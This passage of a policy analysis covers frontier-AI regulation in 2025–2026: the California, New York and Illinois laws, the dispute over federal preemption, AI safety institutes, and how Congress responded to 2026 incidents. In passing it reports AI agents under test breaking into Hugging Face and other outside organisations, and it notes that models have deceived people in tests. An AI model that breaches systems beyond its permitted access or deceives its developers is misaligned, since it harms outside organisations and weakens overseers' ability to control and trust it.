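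| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Published framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Developers above the same computing and revenue thresholds | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Much the same developers as SB 53 | Published framework, incident reports, stronger whistleblower protection, annual audits | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

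Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed, a developer would hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, and the payment couldn't depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted documents and report whether the developer had followed its own framework and the law. The developer would then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Because developers write their own frameworks, an auditor could approve a developer that faithfully followed a weak one.

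The senate's version defined a reportable incident narrowly. A developer had to report the theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, only if it injured or killed someone or caused catastrophic damage. The main exception was for a model that deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The definition would therefore exclude many warning shots, the incidents a government most needs to learn from. SB 53 uses much the same definition.

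Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no cost threshold, but the computing threshold in all three state laws could also become outdated. Training DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of that threshold.

The fines are small for a large company. If a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion repeatedly broke the law, the Illinois senate's version would have allowed a fine of up to $3 million per violation. The EU could fine the same company $600 million.

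### Washington against the states

Lawyers disagree about whether the state laws form a coherent system. Levi and colleagues describe a "patchwork", while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". The second description is more accurate for frontier developers. The Illinois law largely copies the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A company could probably use one framework in all three states. "Patchwork" better describes the many other state laws on subjects such as hiring and deepfakes.

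The Trump administration wanted a single national AI policy. Congress had considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. A Townhall columnist urged Congress to revive the ban, arguing that conflicting state rules would stifle innovation.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list those it found most burdensome and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. He also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Governor Hochul of New York signed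 the RAISE Act later that month, and Governor Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 seven months afterwards.

By July 2026, no federal statute on frontier developers had replaced the state laws. The Congressional Research Service says the federal approach relies on agencies' existing powers and companies' voluntary commitments, and that much of the legislation proposed since 2023 also emphasised voluntary guidelines.

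### Why Congress did not act

*Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) examined 150 AI bills introduced in the 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025. Only 17 got out of committee and none became law. Congress did include some AI measures in its annual defence act, but they dealt with matters such as training and recruitment, not regulation. During the same period, states considered 636 AI bills and passed more than 100.

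Staff often blamed an unusually unproductive Congress, which passed only 3% of its bills, compared with 7% in each of the previous two. This partly explains why all 150 AI bills failed. But if each had an independent 3% chance of passing, the chance that all would fail was only about 1% (0.97¹⁵⁰). The real chance was higher, because many bills overlapped and tended to fail together. In the previous Congress, 6 of 75 AI bills (8%) became law, close to the 7% rate for all bills. AI bills therefore seem to have become harder to pass as interest in AI grew.

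*AI at the Brink* (Carvão, Ancheva and Atir, 2025) reports on interviews with 49 people, about half of them members of Congress or their staff and the other half from the AI industry. One staff member said Congress was most comfortable reacting to "a rupture or big problem" and was "mostly in a watching position". Another said members were almost afraid to push any one solution because it could have real consequences. Others mentioned competition with China, party divisions and the industry's influence.

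This supports the theory that governments wait for a crisis, but it isn't independent proof. The interviews were confidential, and people in Congress may prefer to say they are waiting for a clear problem rather than that lobbyists have blocked a bill. The congressional staff interviewed thought inaction suited the companies, while people in the industry often said they wanted clear federal standards to replace differing state rules. Both could be right if companies favour a federal law mainly because it would be weaker than the state laws it replaced.

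### Institutes that test models

Governments found it easier to create institutes than to pass laws. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park in England. In 2025, the British institute became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute has a budget of about £66 million a year, while Congress has given the American one about $10 million.

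Neither institute could require a company to hand over a model. They tested models before release with developers' permission, and a company could refuse or allow too little time. Companies did benefit from cooperating, though. An employee of one leading developer told Carvão and colleagues that government partners could run some tests on catastrophic risks that the company probably could not legally have run alone. Many congressional staff members thought the American institute did good work but lacked money, and one doubted that its work was what the situation required.

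In its 2024 election manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models, and that July the new Labour government said it would seek suitable legislation. By July 2026 it had not introduced a bill, reportedly in part because ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration. Britain therefore had perhaps the best government testing of advanced AI of any country, but no law requiring developers to act on the results.

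### What each government had ready

Using the five forms of preparation, the position in the summer of 2026 was roughly this:

| | EU | Three American states | US federal government | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Tests and reports from model providers | Company frameworks and incident reports | Voluntary tests | Voluntary tests by a larger staff |
| Capacity | A central AI Office, but late standards and national authorities | Small offices | Small institute | Well-funded institute |
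| Legal authority | Power to demand information and impose large fines from August 2026 | Power to impose small fines | No specific power over frontier models | No specific power over frontier models |
| Rules | Binding for model providers, postponed for high-risk uses | Mostly disclosure, with audits in Illinois from 2028 | None for frontier developers | None for frontier developers |
| Public agreement | Large majority in Parliament, then pressure for delay | Support from both parties in Illinois | Dispute over whether states may regulate | Manifesto promise, not yet kept |

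The EU knew less about AI progress than its laws suggest. In a 2025 speech, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050 and now expected it within a year. But Negele and colleagues found that European institutions had little ability to follow frontier AI themselves, and proposed that she commission a report on preparing for AGI.

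Public agreement was the least developed of the five. Legislative votes show that politicians agree, but not that the public has accepted the burdens of a rule.

### Early action or retreat?

The 27-member European Union and three American states passed binding laws on frontier AI before any catastrophe, which can be read as evidence that democracies can act early. But lawmakers dropped or postponed whatever would have cost companies much, which could mean that democracies can't hold to expensive rules without a crisis.

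Many of the surviving requirements cost frontier developers little. Publishing a safety framework, for example, adds little expense, especially since many developers had already promised to do it at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. New York lawmakers dropped a rule that might have stopped a profitable release, and California's governor vetoed another. Governments likewise banned CFC spray cans before banning uses of the chemicals that were costlier to give up.

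But a weaker law is not always a retreat. SB 1047's cost threshold was a flaw that even someone who wanted strict rules could have had reason to fix. The EU's postponed duties mostly concern everyday uses such as hiring and lending, so keeping the original date would have done little to prepare Europe for losing control of a highly capable model. Legislatures also weaken bills on many other subjects, sometimes even after a disaster, so the record can't show that a crisis would have saved the tougher provisions.

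Rules also sometimes became stricter, which is hard to explain under the pessimistic reading. Illinois required audits less than ten months after California settled for disclosure, with no disaster in between. Audits are more intrusive than disclosure, but lawmakers delayed the first ones until 2028, which gives the industry time to seek changes.

The EU's duties for model providers are the best evidence for the optimistic reading. They took effect on time in August 2025, although European companies had asked for a two-year pause in these duties too. They require developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks as well as describe them. It is less certain that the Commission will enforce them strictly. Most of the companies it would have to fine are American, and President Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American firms.

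## Did the AI incidents of 2026 bring political action?

Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois audit law on 6 July 2026. Five days later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests dating back to April.

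These incidents were warning shots, but they are an imperfect test of the theory that sudden events open policy windows. A much-publicised resignation and a national election followed within four months, and either could have prompted politicians to act without any break-in.

By early December, Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI. The incidents had brought attention, promises and proposals, but attention fades, companies can drop their promises, and a bill binds nobody until a legislature passes it.

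| Date in 2026 | Response | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act | Proposal |
| 28 July | Employees of AI companies publish a letter | Attention |
| 8 September | A researcher who has left Anthropic warns that AI could kill everyone | Attention |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower development | Attention, with one promise |
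| 23–24 September | Sanders and Casar introduce bills to ban superintelligence | Proposal |
| 25 September | The United States announces an AI incident channel with China | Promise |
| 29 September | Six technology executives sign an accord with President Trump | Promise |

### Bills within two days

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require companies with the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut those systems down, and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

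The bill would probably not have covered the breach at Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. OpenAI had not released the model involved, and the breach began during a test. A law written to address that incident would have to cover what developers do with models before release.

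On the same day, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. The two drew the bill from a broader draft they had published seven weeks earlier, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). This fits Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurs, who keep a proposal ready.

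### September's alarm

The biggest burst of attention in Congress came after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, giving up his shares. He wrote on 8 September that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and several current employees publicly agreed. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, then called for urgent action.

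Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed no sign of hurrying. The House had four working days left before a six-week election recess, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards. Many others were already describing AI as a task for 2027.

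Some Democrats also doubted the warning. One senior committee member told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. A resignation can show that an insider is worried, but it gives legislators no evidence they can examine. The Hugging Face breach was better evidence of what AI systems could do, although it harmed few people outside the industry.

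On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate the pace of development, and governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. The other two depend on competitors and governments.

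### A ban, an accord and a channel

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, made the most radical proposal. Their bills would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Nobody could train or modify an advanced system until the department had a full staff and safety rules. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the House bill generally sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, which the department would adjust annually. The EU uses the same figure for systemic risk, while the American state laws start at 10²⁶. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

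The bills also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to deceive people or to modify the system's own functions. Researchers have seen models deceive people in tests, so the bills, if read strictly, might ban products that companies sell today. Another weakness is that the pause lasts until the new department has a full staff, so Congress could prolong it for years by underfunding the department.

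The White House preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The Associated Press reported that its measures were largely voluntary, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, but that it left room for later regulation. A company that abandons the accord will risk only embarrassment, whereas Illinois law will prohibit developers from refusing an audit from 2028.

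Four days before the accord, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States had announced a channel with China for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called an AI dialogue. An incident channel is one of the cheaper preparations that Chatham House recommends.

### What the incidents did not cause

A law that followed the incidents wasn't necessarily a response to them. If Pritzker had signed the Illinois law three weeks later, many people would have called it a response to the Hugging Face incident. Two Californian bills also predate the incidents. SB 813 began as a plan for private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 as a register of AI auditors. Their sponsors introduced both in February 2025, so the incidents may have affected the bills' prospects but can't have prompted them.

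The EU gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August, but lawmakers had fixed that date two years earlier. In Britain, a government update on AI policy on 7 September listed no bill on frontier models. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one, which showed political attention but did not change the law. Australia's government had decided in December 2025, well before the incidents, to rely mainly on existing laws.

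The clearest contrast is with a different scandal, which was followed by federal action within weeks. On 29 October, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials suspected a woman close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, of working for Chinese intelligence. She had worked for a company already accused of helping restricted chips reach China. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres. A week later, the department put the company she had worked for and six others on a trade blacklist.

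Officials may have been working on the rule before the scandal, but they could issue it quickly because Congress had long ago given the department authority over exports. No department had comparable authority over how a developer tests its models. Chip exports also divide the parties less, and House leaders of both parties supported adding further restrictions to the annual defence bill.

### A new Congress

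Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. They took at least 259 of the 435 House seats and Republicans took at least 173, according to the Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). On 2 December, three House races were still open, pending a recount in Minnesota and two runoffs in Louisiana (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026). Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and Republicans 44, CBS News reported after the last race in *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026).

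Lau and colleagues see a mandate to deal with AI, citing an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. That is stronger evidence than a general poll on whether AI is moving too fast, but the question combined two subjects, so a voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills could give the same answer as one afraid of superintelligence. CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* attributes the election result mainly to prices, the war with Iran and concern about corruption.

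The party's plans for its first 100 days reflect those priorities and include restoring health spending and investigating the administration. AI will compete with these plans for floor time, although Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause on advanced AI at the top of the agenda from the first day.

Members also disagree about who should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their committees' jurisdiction. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, had not said whether he supported a joint committee. There was less resistance to a smaller step, the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen House members joined. The caucus plans to gather information quickly when an AI system malfunctions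 and advise Congress on how to respond.

### The votes a law would need

A Democratic majority in both houses is enough to start a bill but not to make it law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, in which opponents block a vote by prolonging debate. If the president vetoes a bill, overriding him takes two-thirds of the voting members in each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

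| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The table uses confirmed seats and counts independents who sit with the Democrats as Democrats. If every Democrat voted to override a veto, the override would also need 18% of House Republicans and 25% of Republican senators, so it would be harder in the Senate. Each Democrat who voted against the bill would have to be replaced by another Republican. A ban on superintelligence would probably lose some Democratic votes, while a law on incident reporting might lose none.

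Congress has seldom overridden a presidential veto. Trump issued ten in his first term, and Congress overrode only one, on the annual defence bill, which members of both parties badly wanted to pass.

Wiblin, who supports strong regulation, thinks 60 Senate votes are within reach because several Republican senators, including Josh Hawley and John Kennedy, already want action. He considers 67 unlikely at the current level of concern, unless Congress weakens the bill so much that it is of little use. He suggests that members try to get round a veto by attaching money for the government's AI testing centre to a bill the president needs, or by refusing to confirm nominees whose views on AI they reject.

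Congressional committees could also hold hearings, where they can make company staff answer questions under oath without the president's consent. Members could ask which models a company is training and whether it has withheld embarrassing safety results. The government would learn more, but no one would gain the power to stop a dangerous model.

### Floor or ceiling?

Even supporters of a federal law disagree about what should happen to state laws. A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more, or a floor, which allows them to. Suppose Illinois wanted its auditors to judge whether a developer's safety framework was good enough, as well as whether the developer had followed it. The state could add that requirement under a floor but not under a ceiling.

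The FRONTIER Act began as something close to a ceiling on state regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the act covers developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft Obernolte and Trahan published in June would have blocked state laws for three years. More than 200 state lawmakers objected, including the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, who later told a conference that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

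On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that made the federal rules a minimum instead of a maximum, so that stricter state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she also planned to add audits of recursive self-improvement and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Lieu, who had become the fourth-ranking House Democrat, was drafting a testing and audit bill that would also leave stricter state laws in place.

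These changes make the proposals stronger but could make them harder to pass. For the industry and many Republicans, the main benefit of a federal law is a single national standard. If states can keep adding rules, companies that operate nationally gain less from the bill, and four Republican senators have less reason to support it. Trahan doesn't need Obernolte's vote in the House, but his support might have helped win over Republicans in the Senate.

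In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that conflicting rules are especially expensive for small companies and might make some services withdraw from certain states. Keith also reports that Alan Butler, a privacy campaigner, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would leave states with little reason to add their own.

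Schruers's association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About 94% of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how much state laws slow adoption, which is the point in dispute. It also covers all kinds of state AI laws, whereas the FRONTIER Act would deal with only a few very large developers.

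### The administration's reasons

President Trump treats AI as a race with China. In September he told the UN General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence "wins" and that the United States was leading by a lot, and he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. According to the Associated Press, he also sees the industry as an engine of the American stock market. His Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out compulsory licences for new models, but it includes measures against national security risks.

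The argument about China is strongest against a pause that binds only American companies. Chinese companies could keep working, and the United States would give up part of its lead without making the world much safer. Sanders and Casar partly accept this argument, since their bill would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. But Casar would not wait for an agreement before starting the pause at home.

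The same argument is harder to apply to modest duties. An incident report takes an employee a few days to write, and is unlikely to decide a race that the president says his country is winning comfortably. Security rules could even protect the lead by making models harder to steal. A supporter of the administration's view could reply that small duties tend to grow, and that officials who receive reports will soon ask for the power to act on them.

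The White House has opposed modest rules too. In a February 2026 letter to Utah's Senate leader, it called Fiefia's AI bill "unfixable". The bill would have required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection from large developers. A House committee approved it without dissent, but it died in the state senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then defeated a sitting senator in the Republican primary. The White House was objecting to a state bill, so it might still accept similar requirements in a federal law. Its March proposal to Congress asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

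After the election, Trump said he had "total veto power" but was open to working with Democrats who had good ideas, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). He was speaking about legislation in general.

### Why there was no federal law

One explanation is that the harm was too small. The breaches hurt companies in the AI industry but made no noticeable difference to most voters' lives. Wiblin believes that only another demonstration at least as shocking as the last one would change the president's mind or produce enough votes to override him.

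But attention did not follow the size of the harm. Coxon's resignation injured nobody, yet it led to more activity in Congress than the July disclosures did. Evidence from natural disasters also weakens this explanation.

A second explanation is that one person, the president, can block legislation. This fits Trump's statements and the action taken by states with willing governors. However, no frontier AI bill reached him in 2026, and House leaders never scheduled a vote on one. His opposition may have discouraged them, but Johnson's control of the timetable and the committees' inaction were separate obstacles. The Speaker will be a Democrat from January, which will make the president's role easier to judge.

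The third explanation is that too little time had passed. OpenAI's disclosure came only 136 days before 4 December, and Congress was away for much of that period. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act almost 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill and its main banking reform 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed. At those speeds, Congress would pass an AI law in December 2027 or May 2028. The Patriot Act took 45 days, but it followed thousands of deaths. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

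The three explanations lead to different expectations for 2027.

| Explanation | What it predicts for 2027 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The harm was too small | Bills stall unless a worse incident affects ordinary people | A strong law passes without a worse incident |
| One veto holder can block it | Congress passes a bill and the president vetoes it, or its sponsors weaken it to avoid a veto, while states keep legislating | A strong bill dies in the Democratic House, or the president signs one |
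| Too little time has passed | Committees hold hearings and approve a bill, and a law follows by late 2027 or 2028 without another shock | No bill has left committee by the end of 2027 |

More than one explanation could be right. If a worse incident persuaded the 11 Republican senators needed to override a veto, both the harm and the veto would have mattered. A weak law would also be hard to interpret. If Trump signed a bill that required only incident reports, supporters of the time explanation could say they were right, while others would say that Congress had removed everything he might have vetoed.

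The states will provide a separate comparison with Congress, because the president cannot veto their bills. Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and gained full control of six more state governments. In Utah, Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill as a member of the state senate, which stopped it last time. If states pass stronger laws in 2027 and Congress passes none, the difference is less likely to be due to the size of the harm or the shortage of time, which are the same for both.
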